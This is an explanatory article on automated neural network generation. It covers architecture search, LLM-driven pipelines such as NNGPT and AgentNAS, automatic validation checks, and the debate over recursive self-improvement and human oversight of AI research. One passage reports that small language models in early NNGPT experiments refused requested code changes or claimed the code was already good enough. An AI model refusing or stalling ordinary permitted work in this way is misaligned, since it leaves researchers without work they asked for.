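# Fully automated generation of neural networks and the role of people in AI development

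## How a neural network is built and which steps can be automated

In fully automated generation of neural networks, software proposes a network, writes its code, trains it, measures its performance and uses the result to propose the next one, without human intervention during the run. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Such programs recognise faces, translate text and produce the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT. For most of the field's history, people designed each network by hand, and researchers have handed that work to software piece by piece. The companies that build the largest AI systems now use those systems for a growing share of their own research, so what people still do in AI development has become a question of public policy as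 well as engineering.

### A small image classifier

For example, a network might sort colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and lorries. It receives each photograph as 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces ten values, which a fixed formula turns into probabilities, one for each kind of object.

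The architecture of a network is which layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. Suppose the first layer slides 16 small filters, each 3 pixels by 3, across the photograph. This layer has 448 weights. A second layer applies 32 filters to the output of the first and has 4,640 weights. After each of these layers, the network halves the height and width of the picture. A final layer connects the remaining 2,048 values to the ten outputs using 20,490 weights, which brings the total to 25,578. Adding a third layer of filters would change the architecture and the number of weights. The architecture does not include the values of the weights, which nobody picks by hand.

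Training sets them. The weights start out random, so the untrained network gives each kind of object a probability of about 0.1. A formula known as the loss turns error into a number; a common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. At *p* = 0.1 the loss is 2.3, and at *p* = 0.9 it is about 0.1. The software takes a batch of, say, 100 photographs, computes the average loss *L* and its slope with respect to every weight *w*, and moves each weight a little way downhill:

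*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

With 45,000 training photographs, one pass over the data takes 450 of these updates. A network this small may need a few dozen passes, which take minutes in total on one graphics card. The symbol η is the learning rate, the size of each step. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes are hyperparameters, which are settings that a person or a program fixes before training begins. Many authors also count the number of layers as a hyperparameter, so hyperparameters and architecture are not strictly separate.

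High accuracy on the training photographs proves little, because a network can fit the peculiarities of those particular pictures. Developers therefore split their data. The University of Cambridge's *AI project lifecycle*, a guide for researchers, lists a training set, a validation set and a test set. Developers compare designs and settings on the validation set and leave the test set unused until they have made their final choice. They need the third set because the highest validation score among many designs tends to overstate that design's accuracy. At around 70% accuracy, a measurement on 5,000 validation photographs has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. If a hundred designs were equally good and their errors independent, the best scorer would look about 1.6 points better than it is. Testing it on photographs that played no part in the choice corrects for this. The University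 of Florida's *AI and the research project lifecycle* describes only two sets, and the researcher adjusts hyperparameters and retrains until the test results are satisfactory, which makes the test set a validation set in practice. Software that tries thousands of networks has the same problem on a larger scale.

### The steps, and what it would mean to automate each

Development repeats itself, and a developer may go round the middle of the following sequence dozens of times before reaching the end.

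| Step | In the case of the classifier | What automating it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the goal and the data | Decide which ten kinds of object matter; collect and label photographs | Software picks the problem, or gathers and labels the examples |
| 2. Propose a design | Two layers of filters and an output layer; a learning rate | Software generates architectures and settings |
| 3. Write the code | Express the design as a working program | Software fills in a template, or a language model writes the program |
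| 4. Train | Run the updates | Software starts the run, notices crashes and restarts it |
| 5. Measure | Compute accuracy on the validation set | A script computes the score, or another AI system grades the outputs |
| 6. Interpret | Notice that the network confuses cats with dogs, and work out why | An AI system reads the results and offers a diagnosis |
| 7. Decide what to try next | Add filters, collect more photographs or stop | A rule or an AI system picks the next experiment from the results so far |
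| 8. Release | Judge the network good enough and put it into a product | Software deploys whatever passes a fixed threshold |

The core of training was automatic from the start, since no person could set 25,578 weights by trial and error. Counting correct answers could also always be done by a script. Newer developments concern the steps around these two. Automating a step rarely removes people from it altogether. For example, someone who writes a program to propose designs decides which designs it can propose.

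Research on the largest systems follows a similar cycle, with the work divided between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with staff of AI companies, officials and academics. It separates the scientists' tasks (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results, deciding which ideas deserve computing time) from the engineers' (writing the code for experiments, watching for crashes, fixing bugs, building datasets). In the table, the engineers' work falls mostly in rows 3 and 4 and the scientists' in rows 2, 6 and 7. AI appeared to help most with engineering, especially coding. One participant from a leading company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand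 practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Companies also used language models at very large scale to filter training data and grade answers, work that once needed human judgement. Toner and colleagues point out that AI research also depends on raising money, hiring and obtaining hardware, which are not in the table.

### Language models and agents

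Most of the recent automation relies on large language models (LLMs). The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, defines an LLM as a deep learning model trained on large bodies of text to generate and interpret text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The training text includes a great deal of program code. Since a neural network's architecture is a short piece of code, a system that can write programs can also propose networks, and the steps in rows 2 and 3 of the table become one.

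An LLM on its own stops after it replies, while an agent keeps working and uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* explains that an agent completes several steps of a task without needing input at each one. An agent asked to improve the classifier could write the code, run it, use the error message to correct the mistake, check the accuracy and change the design.

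A simpler arrangement uses an LLM inside a generation pipeline, software that runs operations in an order its builders set in advance. *NNGPT* (2025) describes a pipeline in which the LLM receives a plain-language description of the task and a few existing networks as examples, then writes a new network. Other software checks the format of the code, removes duplicates and trains the remaining networks. An agent is more flexible but harder to predict, because much of the order of its operations depends on what the LLM produces along the way.

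### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

The automation of AI research is the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development. Some definitions are broader than others. Toner and colleagues include any use of AI that speeds up progress in the field, and deliberately draw no sharp line between helping a researcher and replacing one. By that definition, a programmer at an AI company who accepts a useful suggestion from a coding tool has automated a little AI research. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, which suggests something closer to handing over a task.

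Either way, a feedback loop becomes possible in which more capable AI does more research, and that research yields more capable AI. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects formulations of this idea, starting with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Most people now call this recursive self-improvement, a term with a loose and a strict sense. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished the two in a newsletter that Cunningham quotes. In the loose sense, which Clark calls "prosaic", AI produces a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the companies that develop it. In the strict or "maximalist" sense, an AI system designs its own successor autonomously. Anthropic's own publication on the subject uses the strict sense,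 and AISI also reserves the term for full automation, without human intervention.

Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. Some apply it to any use of AI to improve models, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that this modest form has existed for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Elon Musk said that each of his company xAI's models is "built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated. These claims can both be true if the first refers to self-improvement in the loose sense and the second to the strict sense.

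In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky meant something still narrower when he discussed recursive self-improvement in 2008, namely a running AI system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. The difference matters in practice because a company that trains a separate successor needs computing hardware and time, and somebody can inspect the successor before putting it to work. A program that edits itself while running might involve no such delay and give people no chance to inspect the new version before it runs.

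People disagree about how much the loose sense should worry anyone. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues that the danger lies in letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. It warns that a broader fear of recursion leads to policies against a long-standing and useful practice. That is a fair complaint about vocabulary, but the two senses may be hard to separate. On one path that Toner and colleagues describe, AI takes on a steadily larger fraction of research activities and reaches full automation only at the end, so nobody could say exactly when the strict sense began to apply.

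### Small networks and frontier models

People use the word "model" for both the classifier with 25,578 weights and the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is a very different undertaking. leerob's *Understanding AI* gives 70 billion weights for the larger of two versions of Llama, an older family of openly available language models. That is about 2.7 million times as many as the classifier has. Training a frontier model occupies large data centres for weeks or months, and according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, each leading American AI company has a workforce in the single-digit thousands.

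What automation can do depends on the size of the network. When a trial takes minutes, software can generate thousands of poor networks to find a few good ones. A full training run of a frontier model is too expensive for that, so researchers test ideas on smaller models and have to judge whether the findings will hold for the larger one. A frontier model is also harder to evaluate than the classifier, which has one obvious score. It has to write, reason, program and refuse dangerous requests, and no single score is enough to tell whether a new version is better.

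The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* sorts self-improving systems by what they improve (their behaviour in use, their training, the standard by which they judge success, or the research process itself) and, separately, by whether a human is in the loop, reviews an automatically generated signal, or is absent. A pipeline that generates small networks can run without people and still improve only something very narrow. The image classifier it produces can label photographs but cannot design another network, so it cannot produce a successor. The LLM does the designing, and *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* (2025) used an existing one, DeepSeek Coder, which has 7 billion weights and which its developers had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

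As of late 2026, automation goes much further for small networks than for frontier models. For small networks, software can propose, code, check, train and measure designs unattended, and in some systems the results also guide the next proposals. The pipeline in *NNGPT* added about 1,900 new architectures to a public collection, using datasets and acceptance rules that people had chosen. At the frontier, AI writes much of the code and runs many experiments, and Anthropic says that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development under human supervision. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its own safety framework, the first model the company has released to do so. Yet AISI writes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.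 *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding is limited to disclosed systems, and most of the evidence about work inside these companies comes from the companies themselves.

This raises three questions. How do the pipelines that generate networks work, and what do their automatic checks establish? When a developer says a system runs without human intervention, what have people still contributed to the result before, during and after the run? And as software takes over more of the steps, how does that affect people's ability to understand and direct AI development?

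## How programs generate new networks

Neural architecture search means using a program to design neural networks. Any such program has three parts. Its search space is the set of networks it can propose, its search strategy determines which of them to try, and its performance estimate scores each one.

For the image classifier, a search space might contain every network with two to six layers of filters in which each layer has 16, 32, 64 or 128 filters, either 3 or 5 pixels wide. That makes eight options per layer and 299,584 networks in all (8² + 8³ + 8⁴ + 8⁵ + 8⁶). Training them all on one graphics card, at five minutes each, would take nearly three years. With a search strategy, the software tries only a small fraction of them, ideally using early results to choose which to try next. The performance estimate can also save time if the software trains each network for one pass over the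 data instead of a few dozen. Accuracy after one pass is an imperfect proxy for final accuracy, because some networks improve slowly at first but finish well.

### Reinforcement learning, evolution and gradients

Researchers were already generating networks with genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, at the end of the 1980s. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le later showed that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could find architectures as good as hand-designed ones (Jeong, Kim and Kim, *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, 2026). In their method, a small network called a controller describes an architecture one choice at a time. Software builds and trains the architecture, and its accuracy becomes the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the controller's weights to make well-rewarded choices more likely. Early searches of this kind took up to 22,400 GPU-days, equivalent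 to running one graphics card for 61 years (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, 2026).

Evolutionary search keeps a population of networks. It copies a good one, changes the copy at random (by widening a layer, for instance), trains it, adds it to the population and removes an old one. According to Gu and colleagues, early versions used thousands of GPU-days.

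Both methods required so much computation mainly because they trained every candidate separately. Weight sharing instead trains one large network that contains all the candidates as parts, and each candidate uses that network's weights. ENAS, an early method of this type, reduced the computation from thousands of GPU-days to fewer than ten, according to *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation*.

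DARTS (differentiable architecture search, published in 2019) made the choice of architecture itself something that training can adjust. At each point where a network might use one of several operations, DARTS applies all of them and mixes their outputs:

output = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · *o*ᵢ(*x*), where *p*ᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

Here *o*ᵢ is one of the operations, such as a 3-by-3 or a 5-by-5 filter, and αᵢ is an adjustable number that sets its share of the mixture. Training adjusts the α values to reduce error on the validation data, much as it adjusts ordinary weights to reduce error on the training data. After training, the software keeps the operation with the largest share at each point and discards the rest. DARTS still has to train the oversized network, which Gu and colleagues describe as heavy work, although the title of a paper on one 2019 variant describes a search "in four GPU hours".

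The machine time needed for a search had fallen from decades to an afternoon, but people still defined the search space. DARTS can choose only from a list of operations written by people, and Jeong and colleagues point out that people have to rebuild such lists for each new kind of task. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 project, started from basic mathematical operations instead, but Jeong and colleagues call the amount of computation this required prohibitive.

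### Networks written as code

A language model can propose networks outside any predefined list because it writes them as program code. The search space is every program the model might write that the surrounding software can run. A language model has an advantage over random mutation because its training text contained many published designs, but its proposals tend to cluster around those designs and the examples in the prompt.

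Some earlier systems, such as EvoPrompting in 2023, used a language model only to make the changes in an evolutionary search. In November 2025, the Computer Vision Lab at the University of Würzburg released *NNGPT*, which prompts a language model to produce a complete network and its training settings in a single reply.

The examples for the prompt come from LEMUR, a public collection that the same laboratory built. *LEMUR Neural Network Dataset* (2025) describes networks for classifying images, finding objects in them, dividing them into regions and processing language. Each entry contains a network's code and its measured performance in a standard form. The laboratory designed the collection mainly for fine-tuning language models, or training them further on a narrow task. *LEMUR 2* (2026) is the second version.

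### A pipeline in seven steps

*NNGPT* formulates generation as a chain of functions:

*G*(*P*, *R*) = *C̃*; if *V*(*C̃*) = pass, then *C̃* becomes *C*; *E*(*C*, *T*) = (*m*, *u*)

*P* is the task prompt, which gives the task, dataset, measure of success and sometimes a computing budget. *R* is the set of retrieved examples. The generator *G*, a language model, uses these to write a draft specification *C̃*, which covers the network, data preparation and training settings. The validator *V* accepts the draft, repairs small faults in it or sends it back to the generator for one new attempt. The trainer *E* runs the accepted specification *C* for *T* passes over the data and returns *m*, the accuracy after each pass, and *u*, other records such as the loss and running time. The system later uses these records to update the generator.

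In practice, a cycle has seven steps:

1. The software retrieves networks from LEMUR that score well on the target dataset. It uses one as the main example and draws others at random to support it.
2. It records the task, the dataset, the measure of success and any budget, and loads the language model.
3. It fills in a prompt template that people wrote. The template in *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* holds each example's code next to its accuracy and asks for a network that combines their best features. It also sets rules: the code must contain certain functions, accept colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and use only standard parts of PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks.
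4. The language model writes the new network. The main text of *NNGPT* names a model with 7 billion weights for this job, and its supplement names one with 16 billion.
5. The software checks the format, removes duplicates and trains what is left. To find duplicates, it strips all spaces from the code and computes a short fingerprint of the remainder, which takes less than a millisecond.
6. After every 50 successful training runs, the software fine-tunes the language model on the networks and scores collected so far.
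7. It stores the code, settings and scores in a database, and the accepted networks join LEMUR, where step 1 of a later cycle can find them.

Results affect later proposals by supplying new examples and by changing the language model. The fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights that correct their output. In the few-shot study, there were about 35 million extra weights, or 0.5% of the model. A separate reinforcement learning loop adjusts the same extra weights, using a reward based on whether the code is valid, whether it runs and how accurate the network is after brief training.

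The pipeline also uses a second language model to avoid wasting time on poor networks. This model reads a network's code and its accuracy after the first two training passes, then predicts the best accuracy the network will reach and when. Software can then stop runs that look unpromising. Across eight datasets, the predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the outcomes, and about half were within five percentage points.

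However, the overall correlation probably overstates how good the predictor is. Almost any network does well on handwritten digits and badly on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of a hundred kinds of object, so a predictor could achieve a good correlation just by recognising the dataset. The pipeline needs to rank networks on the same dataset. Within a single dataset, the correlation was 0.35 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs like those in the classifier example, and −0.03 for CIFAR-100. It reached 0.82 only on COCO, a set of everyday scenes.

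The framework also has a language model recommend hyperparameters in a single reply, where the conventional tool Optuna would run many trials. The best fine-tuned model gave settings in the correct format for 465 of 500 networks. Fine-tuning for too long ruined this ability, and one smaller model went from 88% correct after 15 passes to none after 25. On networks from LEMUR, settings from the model that formatted 465 correctly led to slightly higher error than Optuna's (0.65 against 0.64, where 1 would mean that every answer was wrong). Those from CodeLlama, another fine-tuned model, led to slightly lower error (0.60). But the comparison appears to average over Optuna's more than 20,000 trials, including the bad ones that any search produces, whereas someone using Optuna would keep only the best.

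### Counting the networks

The number of examples in the prompt strongly affected how many networks the pipeline produced. All accuracies below were measured after a single pass over the training data.

| Supporting examples | Networks | Share of the one-example count | Mean accuracy, six datasets | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,394 | 100% | 51.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 306 | 9.0% | 49.8% | 7.4% |
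| 3 | 103 | 3.0% | 53.1% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 102 | 3.0% | 47.3% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 121 | 3.6% | 43.0% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 7 | 0.2% | too few to compare | too few to compare |

The third column in *NNGPT*, labeled "success rate", divides the number of networks generated at each setting by 3,394, the number generated with one example. The one-example setting therefore scores 100% by definition. *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* reports a 99.8% failure rate with six examples because it treats the same 3,394 as the number of queries made at that setting, which yielded only seven valid networks. Neither paper gives the number of attempts at each setting, so the true success rates remain unknown.

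A second discrepancy is that the few-shot study lists 1,268 networks for one example, while *NNGPT* lists 3,394. The smaller figure is probably the number of distinct designs, because adding it to the counts for two to five examples gives exactly 1,900, the number of unique architectures that both papers report. If so, well over half of the one-example networks were repeats, although according to the papers the duplicate check rejected only about a hundred programs.

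Longer prompts may still cause problems. The few-shot study attributes the collapse at six examples to a prompt too long for the model to use effectively. But at about 500 tokens per network, seven networks (the main example and six others) total only about 3,500 tokens, so length alone may not explain the collapse.

Three examples gave the highest mean accuracy, and the few-shot study recommends three as the default. That advantage comes almost entirely from CIFAR-100. Without that dataset, mean accuracy is 58.9% with one example and 58.5% with three. One, two and three examples each scored best on two of the six datasets. The study's abstract also reports that three examples gave a gain of 6.5 points at telling men from women in photographs of celebrities, but in the detailed results that gain came with two examples, and three did slightly worse than one. The CIFAR-100 gain appears statistically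 significant (*p* = 0.001), even allowing for the two dozen comparisons in the study.

The examples also influenced the kind of network the language model produced. According to the few-shot study, the networks it examined that were generated from one example were small variations on AlexNet, a plain stack of filters from 2012. With three examples, the model produced hybrids, such as one that combined AlexNet's large final layers with the shortcut connections of ResNet, a later design. One hybrid had a sequence of layer widths, including a layer of 440 channels, that matched none of the reference networks.

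*NNGPT* can also reuse parts of existing programs. Software searches public code for components, gathers each one's dependencies, and tests whether the result compiles and loads. Of 1,289 components, 941 (73%) passed. This shows that they are executable, but the test does not check whether they are correct or useful.

### Learning from earlier attempts

A closed loop is useful only if the results of earlier attempts improve later ones. *NNGPT* reports a small trial of its reinforcement learning loop, which generated 32 networks. After one pass, the networks for handwritten digits averaged 98.8% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for AlexNet variants already in LEMUR. On CIFAR-100, the generated networks averaged 1.6%, compared with 4.6% for the AlexNet variants and 1% for guessing. The generated networks all belonged to a different family from AlexNet, so the good results on digits may be due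 as much to the architecture as to the reinforcement learning. The laboratory treats the trial as diagnostic.

Gu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested feedback more thoroughly and without fine-tuning. Their pipeline prompts the language model to write a network, then prompts it again to read the result and suggest changes. The second prompt includes the best network so far and a memory of the last five attempts, each recorded as a problem, a suggested change and an outcome. The memory includes crashes as well as accuracies. Keeping only five attempts stops the prompt from growing during the search.

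They ran this loop with three language models. The results for CIFAR-10, again after one pass, were as follows.

| Language model | Attempts | Attempts that worked | First accuracy | Best accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2,000 | 76.0% | 28.2% | 69.2% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,000 | 18.8% | 50.0% | 71.5% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 91.0% | 43.2% | 62.0% | 0.42 |

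The rise from first to best accuracy is weak evidence of learning, because the best of 1,519 working networks would beat the first even if the software had made no use of earlier results. The rank correlation in the last column is more convincing. It would be 1 if every network beat all the earlier ones and about 0 if accuracy were unrelated to order. By this measure, the DeepSeek model improved a great deal on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, Qwen's correlation was only 0.04. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the DeepSeek model produced 13 working networks in 2,000 attempts.

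Gu and colleagues also removed the memory, and report that the search then stagnated and failed to beat the first network. Yet one CIFAR-10 run without memory briefly reached about 66%, close to the full system's 69.2%. They dismiss this as an accidental discovery that the search soon lost. But a pipeline can save its best network, so the discovery is still useful to someone who wants one good network.

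A search of 2,000 attempts took about 18 hours on one consumer graphics card. That is about 30,000 times less computing time than the most compute-intensive early searches took, but the comparison isn't like-for-like. Graphics cards have become faster, and estimating a network's performance after one pass over the data takes much less computation. Nobody has yet trained the winning networks fully to see whether they stay ahead, and the paper leaves that to future work.

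Feedback had less visible effect in a study of handwriting recognition. In *LLM-Driven AutoML for Cross-Lingual Handwritten OCR*, Kashaniyan, Ghassemi and Mozayani (2025) had three commercial language models design networks to recognise handwritten Arabic, English and Persian characters. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each made 30 attempts per script, or 270 in all. The models filled in a structured list of layers and settings rather than writing code, and a program converted the list into a network. This limited the search to the kinds of layer the program recognised. Each new prompt contained the training, validation and test accuracy of the previous attempt.

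Average test accuracy ranged from 92.1% to 95.9% across the nine combinations of model and script, and the best single network reached 98.1%. The abstract gives the averages as above 93%, which excludes Claude's result on Arabic. Claude's networks were about as accurate as GPT-5's but several times larger, averaging 6.8 to 9.3 million weights compared with 0.9 to 1.4 million. Because the test accuracy went back into the prompt, the test set was no longer unseen data, and the best scores are likely somewhat too high.

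Kashaniyan and colleagues' results offer little evidence for their conclusion that the loop converges on better designs. If feedback helped, the best networks should have tended to come late. On average they came at attempt 11 of 30, and Claude's best network for Persian was its first. Perhaps the models could already design character-recognition networks well enough that feedback could add little, or perhaps three accuracy figures were too little information to guide changes. The study included no comparison run without feedback, so it can't establish whether feedback helped.

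### Combining language models with conventional search

Jeong and colleagues argue that a language model can propose a strong design quickly, but each proposal is nearly a fresh guess, and the model does not work systematically through combinations of choices. Evolutionary search, an older method, does this if it has a bounded space to search. Their system, AgentNAS, therefore has a language model design both the first network and the search space around it.

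In the first phase, a language model proposes up to eight networks at a time, together with their training settings. Software trains each network for 30% of its planned passes through the data, stopping after an hour at most, and the model receives the scores before proposing more. After at most 160 trials, the software fully trains the eight best candidates, and the best of those becomes the seed. In the second phase, the language model divides the seed into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable components for each, which allows up to 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations. In the third phase, an evolutionary search tries up to 160 of these combinations.

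AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying satellite data to predicting the outcomes of chess games. The seed alone beat them on 10. These results came from single runs, and luck played a part. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the reported error was 38.7%, but the average over ten runs was 45.2%, which is still better than the earlier record of 48.2%. On a task called Language, the single run had an error of 0.49%, but the ten-run average was 2.10%, slightly worse than the record of 2.08%.

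Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks in this way. The evolutionary phase improved significantly on the seed in three tasks and made no reliable difference in the other three. So the combination can help, but most of the performance comes from the language model's first design. In their own comparison, random search did about as well as evolution inside the same slots, which suggests that the search space matters more than the search method.

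On Darcy Flow, a physics problem about fluid moving through porous material, the search's success depended on the alternatives the language model wrote. One model wrote a search space in which every alternative for the most important component kept the same basic operation, and the search found no improvement. A stronger model included a different version of that component, which the search selected, reducing the error. Weaker models sometimes could not build a usable search space.

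### What the pipelines receive ready-made

All of these pipelines start with a task, a labelled dataset and a measure of success that people selected. Kashaniyan and colleagues describe their system as requiring no manual intervention, but they used existing collections of handwriting and wrote a separate program to load the data for each script. The language models were also already trained, and the first examples in the Würzburg work came from LEMUR's original networks, which include well-known human designs such as AlexNet and ResNet.

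The prompts also took trial and error before the pipeline could run unattended. In early experiments for *NNGPT*, a small language model's response to a request for changes was often a refusal or a statement that the code was already good enough. Stricter instructions often caused it to miss parts of the prompt. The laboratory then had a larger model make simple changes to existing networks, such as changing a layer's width, and used the results to teach the smaller one.

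Pipelines differ in how much people specify in advance. Gu and colleagues fixed the training procedure for every network, whereas in AgentNAS the language model also picks the learning rate, the number of passes over the training data and how to vary that data. For seven of its tasks, the AgentNAS prompt used the name TASK_X and gave only the shapes of the inputs and outputs, the loss and whether a high or low score was better. The system could run programs to inspect the data, but it worked out the real subject only for chess. Even for these tasks, people had collected and split the data, supplied the loss and limited the number of trials.

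## How generated networks are checked without a person

Automatic validation is the set of checks and measurements that software uses to accept or reject a candidate, meaning a network that a pipeline has proposed. The validation set is only one part of this process. The checks can establish, in increasing order of difficulty, whether a candidate's code runs, whether the network learns, and whether it is good enough for its purpose. Code can run without the network learning anything, and a network that learns quickly can still be unsuitable for its purpose.

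Pipelines mostly start with the cheap checks, which leaves fewer candidates for the expensive ones.

| Check | Typical cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the code | Milliseconds | Missing brackets, broken indentation | Calls to layers that do not exist |
| Build the network | Usually under a second | Nonexistent layers, impossible settings | Layers whose sizes do not fit together |
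| Trial forward pass | Usually under a second | Mismatched sizes | Networks that run but cannot learn |
| Duplicate detection | Under a millisecond for the simplest method | Copies of earlier programs | The same design written differently |
| Brief training | Minutes | Crashes during training, accuracy near guessing | Slow starters that would finish well |
| Full training | Dozens of times as much | Fast starters that stall | Scores that are high by luck |
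| Test on unseen data | Seconds, but each test set works only once | Overestimates caused by choosing the top scorer | Flaws that the test data share with the training data |

### Running code

In the image classifier, the final layer takes 2,048 values. If a language model rewrites the program and leaves out one of the two steps that halve the picture's width and height, that layer will receive 8,192 values instead. The program still parses, because its syntax is valid, and it still builds, because the software creates each layer separately. It fails only in the trial forward pass, when the software sends a made-up picture through the whole network.

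Other mistakes appear earlier, when the software builds the network. Some of the smaller language models that the Würzburg laboratory tried for *LEMUR 2* called a PyTorch layer named SelfAttention, which does not exist. A parser accepts any name, so it does not catch this error. Pipelines also try to repair faulty code. If a program fails to parse, the image-captioning pipeline in *LEMUR 2* sends it back to the language model with the error message, up to twice. The validator in *NNGPT* allows one new attempt. *LEMUR 2* counts a captioning network as successful if its code passes these checks, it trains for three passes over the data without errors and it receives a finite score. A score of zero meets the last condition, so the 357 networks counted as successful do not necessarily perform well.

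Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, followed a pipeline from the same laboratory through 22 cycles. In each cycle, a language model wrote networks for CIFAR-10, and the software fine-tuned it on those that were new and reached at least 40% accuracy after one pass through the training data. On average, 50.6% of the programs ran and trained. This share did not reliably improve, starting at 44.0%, peaking at 74.5% and ending at 41.8%. The language model did become much better at writing networks that learn quickly, as mean accuracy after one pass rose from 28.1% to 49.5%.

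Automatic checks also miss any fault they were not written to detect. The prompt limited each network to 500,000 weights, but the rejection rules described in the paper do not include counting them. One accepted network ends with six blocks modelled on ResNet, each with 128 filters per layer. If those filters are the usual 3 pixels wide, the six blocks alone contain about 1.7 million weights. Counting the weights takes almost no time and would have caught this.

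### Duplicates

The fingerprints in *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* ignore spaces, so they catch copies that differ only in layout, but they miss a copy if even one variable has been renamed. Indentation affects what a Python program does, so ignoring it could in principle give two different programs the same fingerprint, but the study found no such case among 4,033.

Khalid and colleagues used a looser comparison. Their software cuts each program into overlapping runs of ten tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and computes

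*J* = runs that both programs contain / runs that either program contains

The software rejects a candidate if *J* exceeds about 0.9. A program of 500 tokens has 491 ten-token runs. Changing one number, such as the width of a layer, alters ten of them, so *J* = 481/501 = 0.96 and the software rejects the candidate as a near-copy, even though the architecture is different. Renaming a variable that appears in ten well-separated places alters a hundred runs, so *J* = 391/591 = 0.66 and the software counts an identical network as new. The paper acknowledges both kinds of error. Its 455 "unique" architectures are therefore programs whose text differs enough to pass this check, and the number of different designs could be lower.

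Checking for duplicates before training saves computing time. Khalid and colleagues compared programs after the first training pass, so they trained every duplicate before detecting it. The few-shot study compared them before training and estimated that this saved two to three hours of graphics-card time per duplicate. That estimate fits the study's largest dataset, on which one pass took three hours, much better than it fits CIFAR-10.

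### Predicting the final result

One pass over CIFAR-10 takes one to five minutes per network on a consumer graphics card, according to Khalid and colleagues. At that rate, training 1,000 candidates for 50 passes would take 830 to 4,200 hours. The entire 22-cycle experiment took an estimated 90 to 266 hours. Pipelines therefore rely on proxies, which are quick measurements used to predict the results of longer training.

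The cheapest proxies need no training. One counts the network's weights. Another measures how differently an untrained network responds to different pictures. Since a pipeline mainly needs to know which candidates are better than others, researchers judge proxies by rank correlation, which compares the order a proxy gives with the order after full training. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

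where *n* is the number of networks and *d* is the difference between a network's two positions. Suppose five networks finish in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a proxy predicts B, A, C, E, D. Four of them are one place out, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is a high correlation, yet a pipeline that kept only the proxy's favourite would have lost the best network. Kendall's version, τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Here it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so values of ρ and τ are not directly comparable.

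Khalid and colleagues cite a published range of about 0.50 to 0.82 for ρ among the strongest training-free proxies, so even the best accounts for at most about 67% of the variance in rank (0.82² ≈ 0.67). These figures come from standard collections of networks that researchers have already trained. A typical proxy does worse. Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, list 13 proxies with correlations from −0.27 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10, across a collection of 15,625 networks. Counting weights or arithmetic operations gave at least 0.68. Combining the two counts adds almost nothing, because their correlation with each other is 0.996.

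A proxy can also work in one search space and fail in another. Fisher, which uses the slopes computed in training, had a ρ of at least 0.51 in the collection that Touayouch and colleagues used. *FENAS* (2026) reports a τ of −0.19 for Fisher in a different collection, so the networks it scored higher tended to be worse. More recent proxies are more consistent. *InTrain* (2026) reports a τ of about 0.67 on three datasets, so its proxy puts roughly five pairs in six in the right order. But all three datasets belong to one collection, and a language model that writes free-form code may produce networks unlike any in it.

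### The case for a single pass

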